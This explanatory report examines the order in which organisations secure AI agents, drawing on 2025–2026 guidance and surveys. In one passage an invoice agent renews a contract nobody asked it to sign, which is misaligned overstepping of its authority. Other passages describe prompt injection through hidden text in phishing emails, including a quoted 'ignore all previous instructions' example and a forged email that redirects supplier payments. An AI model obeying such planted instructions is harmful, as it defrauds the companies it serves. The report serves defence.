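# Are AI agents secured in the order that risk warrants?

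## How an AI agent works and where safeguards can be placed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending mail, changing records or running code. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent acts on its own text. It picks a tool, fills in the details of the request, reads the result and decides what to do next, often several times before anyone looks at the outcome. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and manage mailboxes.

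The same ability makes agents hard to secure, because they take in text from strangers and a model can treat some of that text as an instruction. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber agencies from five countries advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. What a safeguard can achieve depends partly on where in the agent's run it is placed.

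### One run of an email assistant

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a loop of six steps. The agent receives its prompts (the developer's standing instructions and any request from a user). It may retrieve documents, and it may reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the parameters to use. The surrounding software executes the call. The result enters the model's context, the running text it works from, and the loop begins again.

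For example, an email assistant in a company's accounts department might receive an email from a supplier asking why an invoice is unpaid. The email is an autonomous trigger, meaning an event that starts the assistant without a person asking. A recurring schedule or a chat notification can also be a trigger. The assistant fetches the supplier's contract from the document store and reads notes it saved from earlier correspondence. It then calls a tool to search the invoice database and finds that a manager approved the invoice but nobody scheduled payment. It asks a second agent, which handles payments, to schedule the payment. This request is an inter-agent message, meaning a task, result or instruction that one agent passes to another. When the payments agent reports back, the assistant replies to the supplier and saves a note for next time.

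A control point is a moment in such a run when a safeguard can inspect, change or stop what happens next. The points below follow *Supported hooks*, a technical specification from the software-security organisation OWASP. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* and Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* are based on similar sets of points. At each point, the safeguard returns one of three decisions. "Allow" lets the step go ahead unchanged, and the table gives the effect of the other two.

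| Control point | What a safeguard can inspect | If it denies | If it modifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (the email arrives) | Sender, recipient, subject and body | The assistant never starts | The assistant starts from an edited email, for instance without hidden text |
| User message (only if a person types a request) | The typed request and the user's identity | The request never reaches the assistant | The assistant receives an edited request |
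| Document retrieval | The search query and the passages found | The passages stay out of the context | Edited passages enter the context |
| Memory read | The stored notes about to enter the context | The notes stay out | Edited notes enter |
| Tool request | The tool, its parameters and the model's stated reason | The tool does not run | The tool runs with different parameters |
| Tool result | The data the tool returned | The assistant cannot use the data | The assistant receives edited data |
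| Handover to the second agent | The task and the agent due to receive it | The second agent never gets the task | The second agent gets an edited task |
| Reply | The finished text and the files it cites | The reply does not go out | An edited reply goes out |
| Memory write | The note about to enter memory | Memory stays as it was | Memory stores an edited note |

The information available to a safeguard depends on where it is placed. In OWASP's worked example, an email warning of a new sign-in starts a personal assistant, which decides to alert its owner by text message. A safeguard at the trigger can inspect only the email. At the tool request, it can inspect the phone number, the wording of the text message and the model's reason for sending it, so a rule there could check that the number belongs to the owner.

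OWASP's control point for replies covers what the agent sends back to its user. An assistant that writes to a supplier often uses a mail tool, and the email then passes through the control point for tool requests. A company that filters only the agent's final response to its user would not inspect that email.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types the text. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. In the accounts department, the equivalent would be a clerk who persuades the assistant to change a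 supplier record that the clerk isn't authorized to change.

Indirect prompt injection arrives in content the agent reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and already listed emails to personal assistants among the delivery routes. They also pointed out that a mail program that can read and send messages could spread an injected instruction from one user to the next, like a computer worm.

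Attackers now use the email route. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which one message carried a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. The message looked like internal correspondence and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by sender reputation. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was. Its other real-world examples included an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising assistant to add a fake priority action to change a vendor's payment details.

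Suppose the supplier's email to the accounts department is a forgery of this type, with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank details before arranging payment. The company's only safeguard is a filter on what users type. The filter never runs, because the email triggered the agent and nobody typed anything. OWASP's scheme treats an email trigger and a user message as separate events.

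Starting the run by hand does not help much. If a clerk types a request to deal with the morning's post, the filter checks that harmless sentence and passes it. The forged email enters the context later, as the result of a tool call that opens the mailbox. Even a filter that is excellent at recognising hostile text can miss this attack, because the text goes through a different control point.

The model itself offers no dependable second line of defence. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's use of a single context for both trusted instructions and untrusted content. Developers put markers between the two, but the model processes everything as one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programmers fixed the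 older flaw by using the database's ability to keep instructions and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully remove prompt injection and advises them to limit its likelihood and impact.

The company could add a filter to incoming email, which would receive the hostile text. But David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Barracuda found attackers hiding instructions in web-page comments, invisible text, encoded data and zero-width characters.

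An injection that gets through can also affect later, unrelated runs if the assistant saves a false "fact" from the email in its memory. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes this risk for agent memory in general. The injection can also spread through the handover to the payments agent, which receives a plain request from an agent it normally works with to pay a certain supplier at a certain account. The wording of that request may no longer look hostile. The six agencies warn that where one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can spread to the agent that trusts it. In their procurement example, the audit logs look legitimate too, because the system carries out the attacker's actions under a trusted agent's identity.

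### Four kinds of safeguard

An organisation can place one or more safeguards at a control point, choosing from filters, authority limits, approval steps, and monitoring that can stop the agent. The main difference between these safeguards is whether they depend on a model's judgement. Filters usually do, while authority limits do not. Approval steps and monitoring do when a model makes the decision.

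A filter labels text as acceptable or not, usually with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. Díaz and colleagues value these models because they can recognise subtle or changing attack patterns that fixed rules miss and make attacks harder to carry out. They also concede that new attacks can fool the models and that the failures are hard to predict. A text classifier may also fail to account for what an action would do. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. The classifier Llama Guard's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding text, although the deletion is irreversible in any context.

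An authority limit restricts what the agent can reach or do and is enforced outside the model. Examples include narrow permissions, a list of allowed recipients, and a sandbox, which confines the agent's code to an isolated environment. Díaz and colleagues describe a rule engine that blocks any purchase above $500, regardless of the model's output. Microsoft gives the example of a fixed rule that stops an email agent from writing to external recipients.

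The accounts assistant could not work under Microsoft's rule, since answering suppliers is its job. Narrower rules might suit it, such as allowing it to write only to the address on the supplier's record and barring it from changing bank details in a run that began with an outside email. The second rule follows David C's recommendation that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person would. Díaz and colleagues note that such rules become hard to write as the number of possible actions grows, and that they handle context badly. An email sent after the agent reads a document may be the summary the user wanted or a theft of the document, and a simple rule can't easily separate the two.

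An approval step pauses the run until a person or an independent check agrees to the action. In the purchasing example, the rule engine asks the user to confirm any purchase between $100 and $500. Ordinary software enforces the pause, but deciding whether to approve the action takes judgement. If a second model makes that decision, it has the same weaknesses as other models. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

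A human approver needs reliable information. In the campaign Mascellino reported, the hidden instructions could make an assistant present a phishing email as legitimate or urgent. A clerk who approves a payment based on the assistant's summary is trusting the component the attacker has manipulated. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the accounts assistant, that would mean showing the clerk the old and new account numbers.

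A monitor that can stop the agent relies on records of what the agent attempts and does. The alarm can come from fixed rules, or from a model or person reading the logs. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an injection. But some actions may already have gone through by the time the alarm comes. Stopping the agent also may not end all the access it was given or the work it started. OpenAI treats ending a task and revoking access as separate operations: a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and work already under way can continue after someone revokes the credential. If the company halts the accounts assistant just after the handover, the payments agent may carry on with its task.

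### Blast radius

Any of these safeguards can fail or leave a gap, so a company also needs to know how much damage would follow. The blast radius is the harm an agent can still do, by mistake or under manipulation, after enforced safeguards have acted. OpenAI uses two related measures alongside it. The reachable surface covers which records and systems the agent can access, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent could cause on its own before a person or system independent of it has to make another decision.

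The accounts assistant's reachable surface includes the mailbox, the contracts, its own notes, the invoice database and, through the payments agent, the company's money. If a person must approve every change of bank details and checks each one properly, the worst completed effect might fall from a fraudulent payment to a leaked contract. Some harm remains, as OpenAI points out about an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Approval before sending, it says, does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

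A filter lowers the chance that a hostile email works, but one that gets through can do as much damage as before, so permissions matter even in a company with good filters. Security specialists say an agent has excessive agency when it has more permissions, tools or freedom to act unsupervised than its task needs. This enlarges its blast radius for no benefit. The six agencies give the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

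### Three meanings of "order"

Whether a company secures its agents in the right order depends on which order one means. The installation order is the sequence in which the company installs safeguards. The risk order ranks what could go wrong by likelihood and size of loss. The autonomy order is the sequence in which the agent gains freedom to act. For example, it might first draft replies for a clerk to send, later answer routine mail alone, and then arrange payments.

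Official advice already links increases in an agent's autonomy to safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. For cyber defence, it advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. OpenAI proposes an "expansion gate" before an agent's reach grows, at which the security team documents credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval.

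The three orders can easily differ. The accounts department might install a filter on user messages in the first week, even though it ranks forged supplier emails as its largest risk. It might then let the assistant answer mail unattended in the second month, before restricting its access to bank details. The question is whether the installation order that guides recommend and organisations follow matches the risk order, and whether the necessary safeguards are in place before each increase in autonomy.

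Installing safeguards out of order of risk is sometimes reasonable. A filter on user messages may be a quick win, a safeguard that a company can install soon and with little work because the agent doesn't have to be redesigned. It makes sense to use one against a moderate risk while engineers work on a harder one. The filter becomes a problem if it creates false assurance, which is more confidence than its protection justifies, and that confidence affects decisions about access or autonomy. For example, a manager might allow the accounts assistant to run unattended because the filter blocked every attack in testing, even though the tests included only attacks typed by users.

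## The order that published guidance recommends

Published advice on securing agents puts different things in order. Some documents recommend which safeguards a team should build first for a single agent. Others recommend which agents a security department should examine first, or which tasks an organisation should hand over to agents first. Technical standards contain no timetable, but they separate required features from recommended ones, and developers may start with the required ones. Two documents can therefore seem to disagree about priorities when they concern different decisions.

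### OpenAI's 2025 guide starts with filters

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025), written for product and engineering teams building their first agents, comes closest to a plain "filters first" order. It recommends three steps for guardrails, its term for a broad group of safeguards. Teams should focus first on data privacy and content safety, then add guardrails as they meet edge cases and failures in real use, and then adjust the whole set to balance security against user experience. The stated reason is that OpenAI has found this approach effective, but the guide doesn't compare it with any other.

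The guide describes seven types of guardrail, six of which check text. These six include a classifier for off-topic requests, a classifier for prompt injection and similar attacks, a moderation service for hateful or violent content, and a filter that looks for personal information in the agent's output. In the main illustration, a customer tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. Several filters check the message before the agent can call its refund function, and the customer gets a refusal if the filters classify the message as unsafe.

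This is direct prompt injection, and the filters are in a sensible place to catch it. In every run the guide illustrates, a user's message starts the agent. Most of the text that a customer-service agent receives from strangers arrives in user messages, so securing those first is defensible. The accounts assistant from the previous section differs because strangers' text reaches it through emails.

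The seventh type of guardrail concerns actions. OpenAI tells teams to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can make the agent pause for further checks or pass the decision to a person. OpenAI also tells teams to combine guardrails with strict access controls and strong authentication, and to have people oversee sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds and payments, until confidence in the agent grows.

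A team that followed the whole guide would therefore have authority limits and approval steps early, but a team that followed only the three steps might not, because access controls appear in the introduction to the guardrails, not in the steps.

The second step also depends on failures being minor and visible. If a support agent gives an odd answer, somebody will probably complain, and the team can add a guardrail. But if the accounts assistant pays a forged invoice, the company may not get the money back. If a contract leaks, the team may never find out and so may never add a safeguard. Human oversight in the early weeks reduces this problem, and OpenAI recommends it partly because it helps teams find failures.

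The filters may also catch a violation too late. By default, OpenAI's software kit for building agents lets an agent start work while the guardrail filters are still checking, and interrupts it if they find a violation. This saves the user from waiting, but an agent with fast tools could in principle complete an action before the check finishes. A permission check at the tool itself avoids this problem because it runs before the action.

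OpenAI advises teams to get as much as they can from a single agent before adding others, because more agents bring complexity and one agent with good tools is often enough. Under this advice, safeguards on messages between agents come later because there are no such messages until there is a second agent. That is reasonable as long as teams add the safeguards when they add the second agent. In OpenAI's kit, one agent hands over to another through a type of tool call, so a check on tool requests could inspect the handover. But the handover also passes on the latest state of the conversation, and any hostile text in it could reach the second agent.

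### OpenAI's 2026 checklist starts with an inventory

OpenAI's August 2026 guidance for chief information security officers, *Agent security in the enterprise*, begins its checklist of first actions with an inventory of every pilot and production agent. The inventory should record who is accountable for each agent, its purpose, which systems and data it can reach, and what actions it can take.

Next, security teams should assess each agent's potential impact, including how hard its effects are to reverse. The expansion gate described earlier comes after that, followed by task-scoped authority, which means an agent should have only the access its work needs, and only for as long as it needs it. An independent check should come before it sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The last three items are realistic testing, fresh reviews after meaningful changes, and plans for intervention.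 None of the seven items includes a filter on user messages.

The seven items are unnumbered, so they shouldn't be read as a strict sequence. OpenAI specifies only the first steps, which are to identify the agents, assign owners and assess potential impact. It also presents the checklist as a way to decide which agents are ready for production or wider use, which suggests that most of the items should be in place by then.

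Agents differ greatly in impact, so assessing impact first lets a security team see where it needs stronger controls. Suppose the company with the accounts assistant also has an agent that summarises public news. The news agent may read far more hostile text, but it can't pay anyone. The security team would start with the accounts assistant if it assessed impact, but might start with the news agent if it counted suspicious inputs.

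OpenAI's invoice example shows why an agent's authority matters even without an attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A prompt-injection filter would not catch this, because there is no hostile text. Limiting the agent to its task and requiring approval for new commitments would stop the renewal.

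In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI mostly illustrated prompt injection with messages that users type. In its 2026 guidance, it described the applications and services an agent interacts with as the most likely route for prompt injection and data loss, and it told companies to test with malicious instructions planted in retrieved content. OpenAI had earlier advised companies to add guardrails after failures appear, but in 2026 it advised them to write down credible failures before expanding an agent's reach. It also advised them to rehearse their response before giving the agent broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

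But this was more a change of emphasis than a reversal. The 2025 tool ratings already covered reversibility, write access and money, much the same things as the 2026 assessment of impact. The ratings were one entry in a list of guardrails, and the assessment is the second item on a checklist, partly because the audience changed. A security chief may be responsible for dozens of agents that other departments built, and so need an inventory that would be of little use to a developer with one agent.

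OpenAI also warns in its 2026 paper that controls which make legitimate work difficult can discourage adoption or push people towards less governed tools, which is an argument for light safeguards early on. While a company spends a year perfecting permissions, its staff might connect their mailboxes to a less governed tool. OpenAI recommends giving the agent a narrow purpose at first and widening it once there is evidence that the limits work.

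### The six agencies start with the choice of task

Six national cyber agencies published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to the New Zealand centre's notice. Before any safeguard, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that an organisation with a repetitive task consider other solutions as well as agents, including cutting or dropping the process if it has little value. An appendix sets out the ordinary cyber security that should be in place before agents are deployed. Once it is, the agencies want agents used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

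Access and autonomy then increase in phases. At first the organisation restricts what the agent can do, for example with a sandbox or interfaces that expose only a few functions. Continuous evaluation should determine when to widen the agent's access and when to reduce it after failures. Organisations can easily overlook the need to reduce access. A company that has let its assistant send email unattended for six months may find it awkward to go back to having it only write drafts, so it helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger the change.

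In a conclusion that ASIS International quotes, the agencies advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. They advise this because greater autonomy amplifies the impact of design flaws, misconfigurations and incomplete oversight. In the accounts department, reversibility could mean holding each new payment for a day before the bank releases it. This slows the work down, which the agencies accept.

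The guidance arranges its safeguards by the stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. Protections between agents come at the design stage, where the guidance says that each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, agents should authenticate every call they make to one another, and handoffs should have strict boundaries. Filters for prompt injection come at the development stage, where the agencies say that input controls can partially mitigate many common risks. By stage, this order is nearly the reverse of "filters first, inter-agent messages later".

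However, recommending a control for an early stage of a system's life does not rank it above other controls. At the design stage, the agencies also tell developers to apply controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including user inputs. Identity and boundaries probably come early because they are hard to add to a finished system, whether or not they address the largest risk.

In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can keep using those old permissions to reach sensitive account functions. Because little separates the agents from one another, the attacker then moves on to those that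 handle billing and refunds. A filter on customers' messages would not help, because the attack comes in through the component.

Authentication lets the payments agent confirm that a request came from the accounts assistant, but the request will still pass if a forged email has manipulated the assistant. The payments agent therefore also needs limits on what authenticated agents may request, such as a rule to pay only accounts already on record.

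The agencies recommend agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well for high-stakes ones. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their examples of actions where an error would be serious enough to require a person's approval: system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Organisations that followed the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need of rules for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further.

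The Australian agency keeps the same order in its later advice on cyber defence. According to GovTech Review, the agency also tells organisations to isolate agents and strictly control interactions between systems.

### What the Agent Control Standard requires

The *Agent Control Standard* concerns software more than organisations. It defines the points at which an agent's software must let a separate program, the "Guardian Agent", decide what happens next. Fogel (2026) dates the public release of version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026 in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a vendor that helped found the standard. In September OWASP (2026) announced that the standard had been donated to its project on generative AI security.

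A draft of the conformance rules for version 0.1.0, which contributors submitted as a proposed change to the project's documents, defines 16 control points, or "hooks". The *Agent Control Standard* draft splits them as follows:

- **Required:** the start of a session, a user message or an autonomous trigger, a tool request, a tool result, the agent's reply, and the end of the session.
- **Recommended where the software can observe the event:** the start and end of each turn, the start and stop of a subagent (an agent that another agent calls on), document retrieval, reading from memory, writing to memory, and the moments before and after the software compacts the agent's context.

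The required group doesn't match a "filters first" order very well, since it includes tool requests, tool results, and either user messages or autonomous triggers. Because the draft says "or", an assistant that can start from either an email or a typed request could meet the minimum with a hook on typed requests alone. The forged supplier email would then start a run without a check at the trigger, although later checks on tool requests would still apply.

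Handovers between agents get weaker protection, because the subagent hooks are only recommended. Some of the information needed to judge a handover is also optional. It belongs to a separate "provenance" profile, which attaches to each piece of data a record of where it came from and what it derives from. A safeguard on the payments agent could use that record to check whether an account number came from the supplier database or from an outside email. Otherwise, the safeguard may receive only a number in a request from a familiar agent.

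An inventory is also optional in the standard, although OpenAI's checklist begins with one. OpenAI's inventory lists a company's agents, while the standard's optional profile lists the models, tools, memory stores and other components inside one agent. Still, a company could conform to the core of the standard without knowing how many agents it has.

### Does a minimum imply a sequence?

A conformance minimum defines what a product must support before its maker can claim to follow the standard, but not what to do first. All six required hooks are due at the same time, and the rules don't rank them. Software should provide the recommended hooks when it can observe the relevant event. That condition is also about feasibility, since some simple agents have no memory or subagents to observe.

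How much a hook protects also depends on what a company attaches to it. Two companies could run the same conforming product and have very different protection. One might enforce a strict rule at every tool request, while the other filters the content of user messages and automatically approves everything else.

Even so, a minimum can set an order in practice. The stated purpose of the draft's tiers is to let a small product ship a useful subset quickly, while more capable deployments add further layers. Fogel similarly describes the simplest deployment as one that implements only the mandatory core. That is fine for a coding assistant in a single developer's editor, but it becomes a problem if the product later gains subagents and nobody adds the recommended hooks. A buyer who reads "conforms to the standard" might also assume the product covers handovers.

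The project's own development plan leaves control of traffic between agents to the last of four stages. The plan appears in a copy of the *Agent Control Standard* readme file that still lists version 0.1 as upcoming. The first stage covers documentation and definitions. Version 1 adds the ability to observe traffic in A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with one another, and version 2 covers inventories of components. Version 3 extends A2A and the tool protocol MCP so that a safeguard can deny or modify a message.

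This is an order for building software, not a ranking of risks. The plan involves extending the protocols, which takes longer than observing them. Part of it also moved forward, as the draft for version 0.1.0 includes MCP traffic in its mandatory core. The draft lists no equivalent requirement for A2A, so a company that relies on the standard to control its agents' conversations may have to wait or build something itself, however it ranks the risks.

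### Microsoft's specification names no order

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, available as a public preview, is a separate project with a nearly identical name and the same initials. It lists eight points at which the software running an agent can request a policy decision: when the agent starts up, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the agent shuts down.

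The eight can cover autonomous triggers and inter-agent messages, though none is specific to either. The documentation describes the input point as covering "user or system input", so a developer could route a triggering email through it. The check before each model call covers the full context the model is about to receive, including anything another agent sent. If the accounts assistant tries to change a supplier's bank details, the check before the tool call applies no matter how the instruction got in.

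The scheme leaves the developer to tell these sources apart. The surrounding software has to track where text came from and supply that information with each request for a decision. If it labels a message from another agent the same way as a request from a clerk, a policy has no basis for treating the two differently. A named control point for handovers would at least remind developers of the difference.

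Microsoft doesn't tell companies which point to use first, but its worked example begins with a fixed rule on a tool request, and it argues for the specification partly by warning against relying on filters. It says classifiers on inputs and outputs often receive isolated text and don't automatically receive information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read. An access token for a chat service may be safe when the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential document, even though the message might look harmless in both cases. Microsoft has a product to promote, but the limitation is real, and it applies most to companies whose agents handle sensitive data and send messages outside.

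### Security vendors now recommend containment first

Vendors of agent security also favour limits on what an agent can do. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury of the vendor Zenity said that companies should start by limiting, before an agent acts, what it could reach if fooled. He cited the place of excessive agency in OWASP's new risk ranking and observed that when an agent has real tools, its failures show up in its actions. Steve Wilson, who founded the ranking and works for the vendor Exabeam, argued similarly for assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around it.

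These recommendations deserve some caution because Bargury also co-created the *Agent Control Standard*, according to the launch announcement carried by CIO Influence, and so has an interest in runtime enforcement. But the six agencies have nothing to sell, and they reached much the same view four months earlier, so "containment first" is less likely to be just a sales message.

### How common "filters first" is

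Among these documents, only OpenAI's 2025 guide explicitly starts with safeguards that judge text, and it combines these filters with access controls and human approval. The prominent guidance of 2026 starts with the choice of task, an inventory of agents or the extent of their access. It would therefore be misleading to say that published advice in late 2026 agrees on starting with filters. These few documents don't show how common that order is in the many tutorials and product guides that developers follow. A company that set up its first agent from the 2025 guide may also still have safeguards that reflect it.

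Published guidance gives more support to the second half of the pattern, leaving inter-agent messages and autonomous triggers until later, though mostly by omission. OpenAI postponed the use of multiple agents in 2025, and the *Agent Control Standard* draft recommends subagent hooks but does not require them. No document advises companies to postpone safeguards on triggers. Documents tend to cover triggers under a general heading such as "input", so a company can easily protect the typed request and forget an email that triggers the agent. The six agencies are the clearest exception on inter-agent messages, because they want authentication and boundaries in the design from the beginning.

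The table sets the documents side by side. For the two technical specifications, "first" means required or available from the start.

| Document | What comes first | What comes later | Reason given | Inter-agent messages and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, guide for developers (AI vendor, 2025) | Data privacy and content safety | Guardrails for failures found in use | Experience with customers | Several agents only when needed; example runs start with a user |
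| Australian Signals Directorate and partners (governments, 1 May 2026) | Low-risk tasks with restricted access | More access and autonomy, after evaluation | Autonomy amplifies flaws, and agents may behave unexpectedly | Authentication and handoff limits at the design stage; triggers fall under general input checks |
| *Agent Control Standard*, draft for version 0.1.0 (industry standard, released 27 May 2026) | Session start and end, user message or trigger, tool requests and results, reply | Subagents, retrieval, memory and other recommended hooks | Small products can adopt a useful subset quickly | Subagent hooks recommended; a trigger hook can stand in for a user-message hook |
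| Microsoft, *Agent Control Specification* (vendor, public preview) | Eight points, in no order of priority | Nothing specified | Scattered controls and text classifiers miss the wider context | No dedicated point for either; general points can cover both |
| OpenAI, checklist for security chiefs (AI vendor, August 2026) | Inventory and potential impact | Wider reach, after an expansion gate | Impact shows where stronger controls are needed | No separate item for either |
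| Zenity's recommendation, in OWASP's announcement (security vendor, September 2026) | Containing what a fooled agent can reach | Nothing specified | An agent's failures show up in its actions | Not addressed separately |

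## What surveys say organisations have put in place

Surveys published in 2026 suggest that companies more often watch their agents, or have people review some actions, than confine agents or stop them quickly. The published figures include too little about filters to confirm that companies install them first. Every sponsor except the technology publisher VentureBeat sells products for the problems its survey describes.

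### Knowing about agents and watching them

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a survey of 750 senior technology staff. IT Brief UK reports that 500 were in the US and 250 in the UK, at organisations with more than 250 employees. Other accounts, such as nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures*, give the sample as 919 organisations, so the figures attributed to Gravitee may not all come from the same respondents.

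Accounts also disagree about the main result. According to Gravitee's press release, firms do not actively monitor or secure 47% of their agents. According to Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, 47% is the share they do monitor or secure. A news article reposted on longform.social puts the unmonitored share at 53%, which fits Quinn's version, so the press release probably reversed the number. Either way, these executives estimate that about half of their agents are not actively monitored or secured. "Monitor or secure" also combines two different safeguards, since a company can log everything an agent does without restricting it.

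A company can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow that security or IT staff had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once.

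The alliance's headline states that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", which goes further than what respondents reported. A company that found one forgotten script and switched it off counts the same as one that finds new agents every week. The result still matters for every other figure in this section, because respondents can only describe the safeguards on agents they know about. Installation rates therefore probably overstate how many agents the safeguards cover.

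In a survey for the vendor Cequence Security, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) asked 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees about their inventories of AI agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 47% cannot reliably inventory their agents. TechInformed describes the same 47% as lacking an automated, centralised inventory. That is a smaller failing, because a company could have a complete inventory in a spreadsheet without having an automated, centralised one.

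Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the full report on the January survey, found that 59% of organisations monitor agents periodically. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token Security, reports that only 16% do so continuously. With a monthly review, an organisation might discover that the accounts assistant had changed a supplier's bank details only after the money was gone.

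### Identities and permissions

When several agents share one credential, each can use all the access that credential grants, and investigators may not be able to tell which agent did what. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 107 companies with more than 100 employees. Only 32% said every agent had its own identity with defined permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some of these companies also reported shared credentials. In all, 69% reported some sharing of credentials, and 22 companies reported separate identities and no sharing.

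EMA's result looks better, with 54.5% of organisations requiring unique identities for agents and enforcing the rule. Another 32% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. In Gravitee's survey, only 22% treated agents as independent identities. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the spread. VentureBeat asked whether agents have their own credentials or share them, while EMA's respondents could have been describing a general policy.

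The figures for narrow permissions vary too. EMA found that 33% of organisations give new agents only the access their task requires. Another 38% give them broad access and review it periodically, and nearly 11% give an agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it. At companies in that last group, the accounts assistant set up by a finance director could do anything in the payment system that the director can. Only 34% check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action.

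In VentureBeat's survey, 49% said they enforce defined permissions while agents run. Kiteworks, a data-security software vendor, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Its *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* reports that 26% technically restrict agents to authorised tasks and data.

Kiteworks' figures come from respondents' answers, although it presents them as measurements of deployed controls, unlike surveys of confidence. Only 64% of the organisations had AI in production, and an organisation that runs no agents has little need to restrict them. If the 26% is a share of all 459 organisations, the rate among those with AI in production could be as high as 41%.

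### Approval steps and ways to stop an agent

Human review is common, at least for actions that companies consider risky. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review higher-risk actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. Kiteworks found a much lower rate, 30%, but it asked about review before an AI system accesses high-risk data. Having a clerk approve each of the accounts assistant's payments would not count, because the assistant has already read the contracts by then.

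When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of the alliance's respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. Yet 66% said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do. Many of these guardrails must therefore be definitions that people apply or check afterwards, not limits on the agents' authority.

Fewer companies have a fast way to stop an agent. Kiteworks found that 21% have a single control that ends an agent's access across all systems. Administrators at the other 79% may still be able to revoke an agent's credentials one system at a time. EMA's results suggest that this is the usual method, since 55% can detect an out-of-scope action within hours but must contain it by hand, while 32% can detect and contain one automatically within minutes.

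An earlier Kiteworks survey produced much higher rates. TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* gives rates of 56% to 59% for monitoring, human review and data minimisation, and 37% to 40% for task limits, stop switches and network isolation. According to SidClaw's *63% of orgs can't enforce what their AI agents are allowed to*, that survey had 225 respondents. Half the companies with stop switches are unlikely to have removed them between the two surveys. The surveys probably differed in their questions and respondents, so the figures don't show a decline. In both, more companies monitor agents than can stop them, though the gap is smaller in the later survey.

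### The missing figures on filters

VentureBeat's finding that 51% of companies use OpenAI's guardrails is the closest figure to a measure of how many have installed filters. But OpenAI uses "guardrails" to cover more than filters, and VentureBeat asked companies which products they had, not what the products did. In its April–May survey, VentureBeat worded the question differently and found that 26% used OpenAI's controls.

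Still, 82% named a product from a model or cloud provider as their main layer of security. Companies seem to use whatever security comes with their platform, as one would expect if they started with the measures that were quickest to adopt. But a provider's bundle may include permission controls as well as filters.

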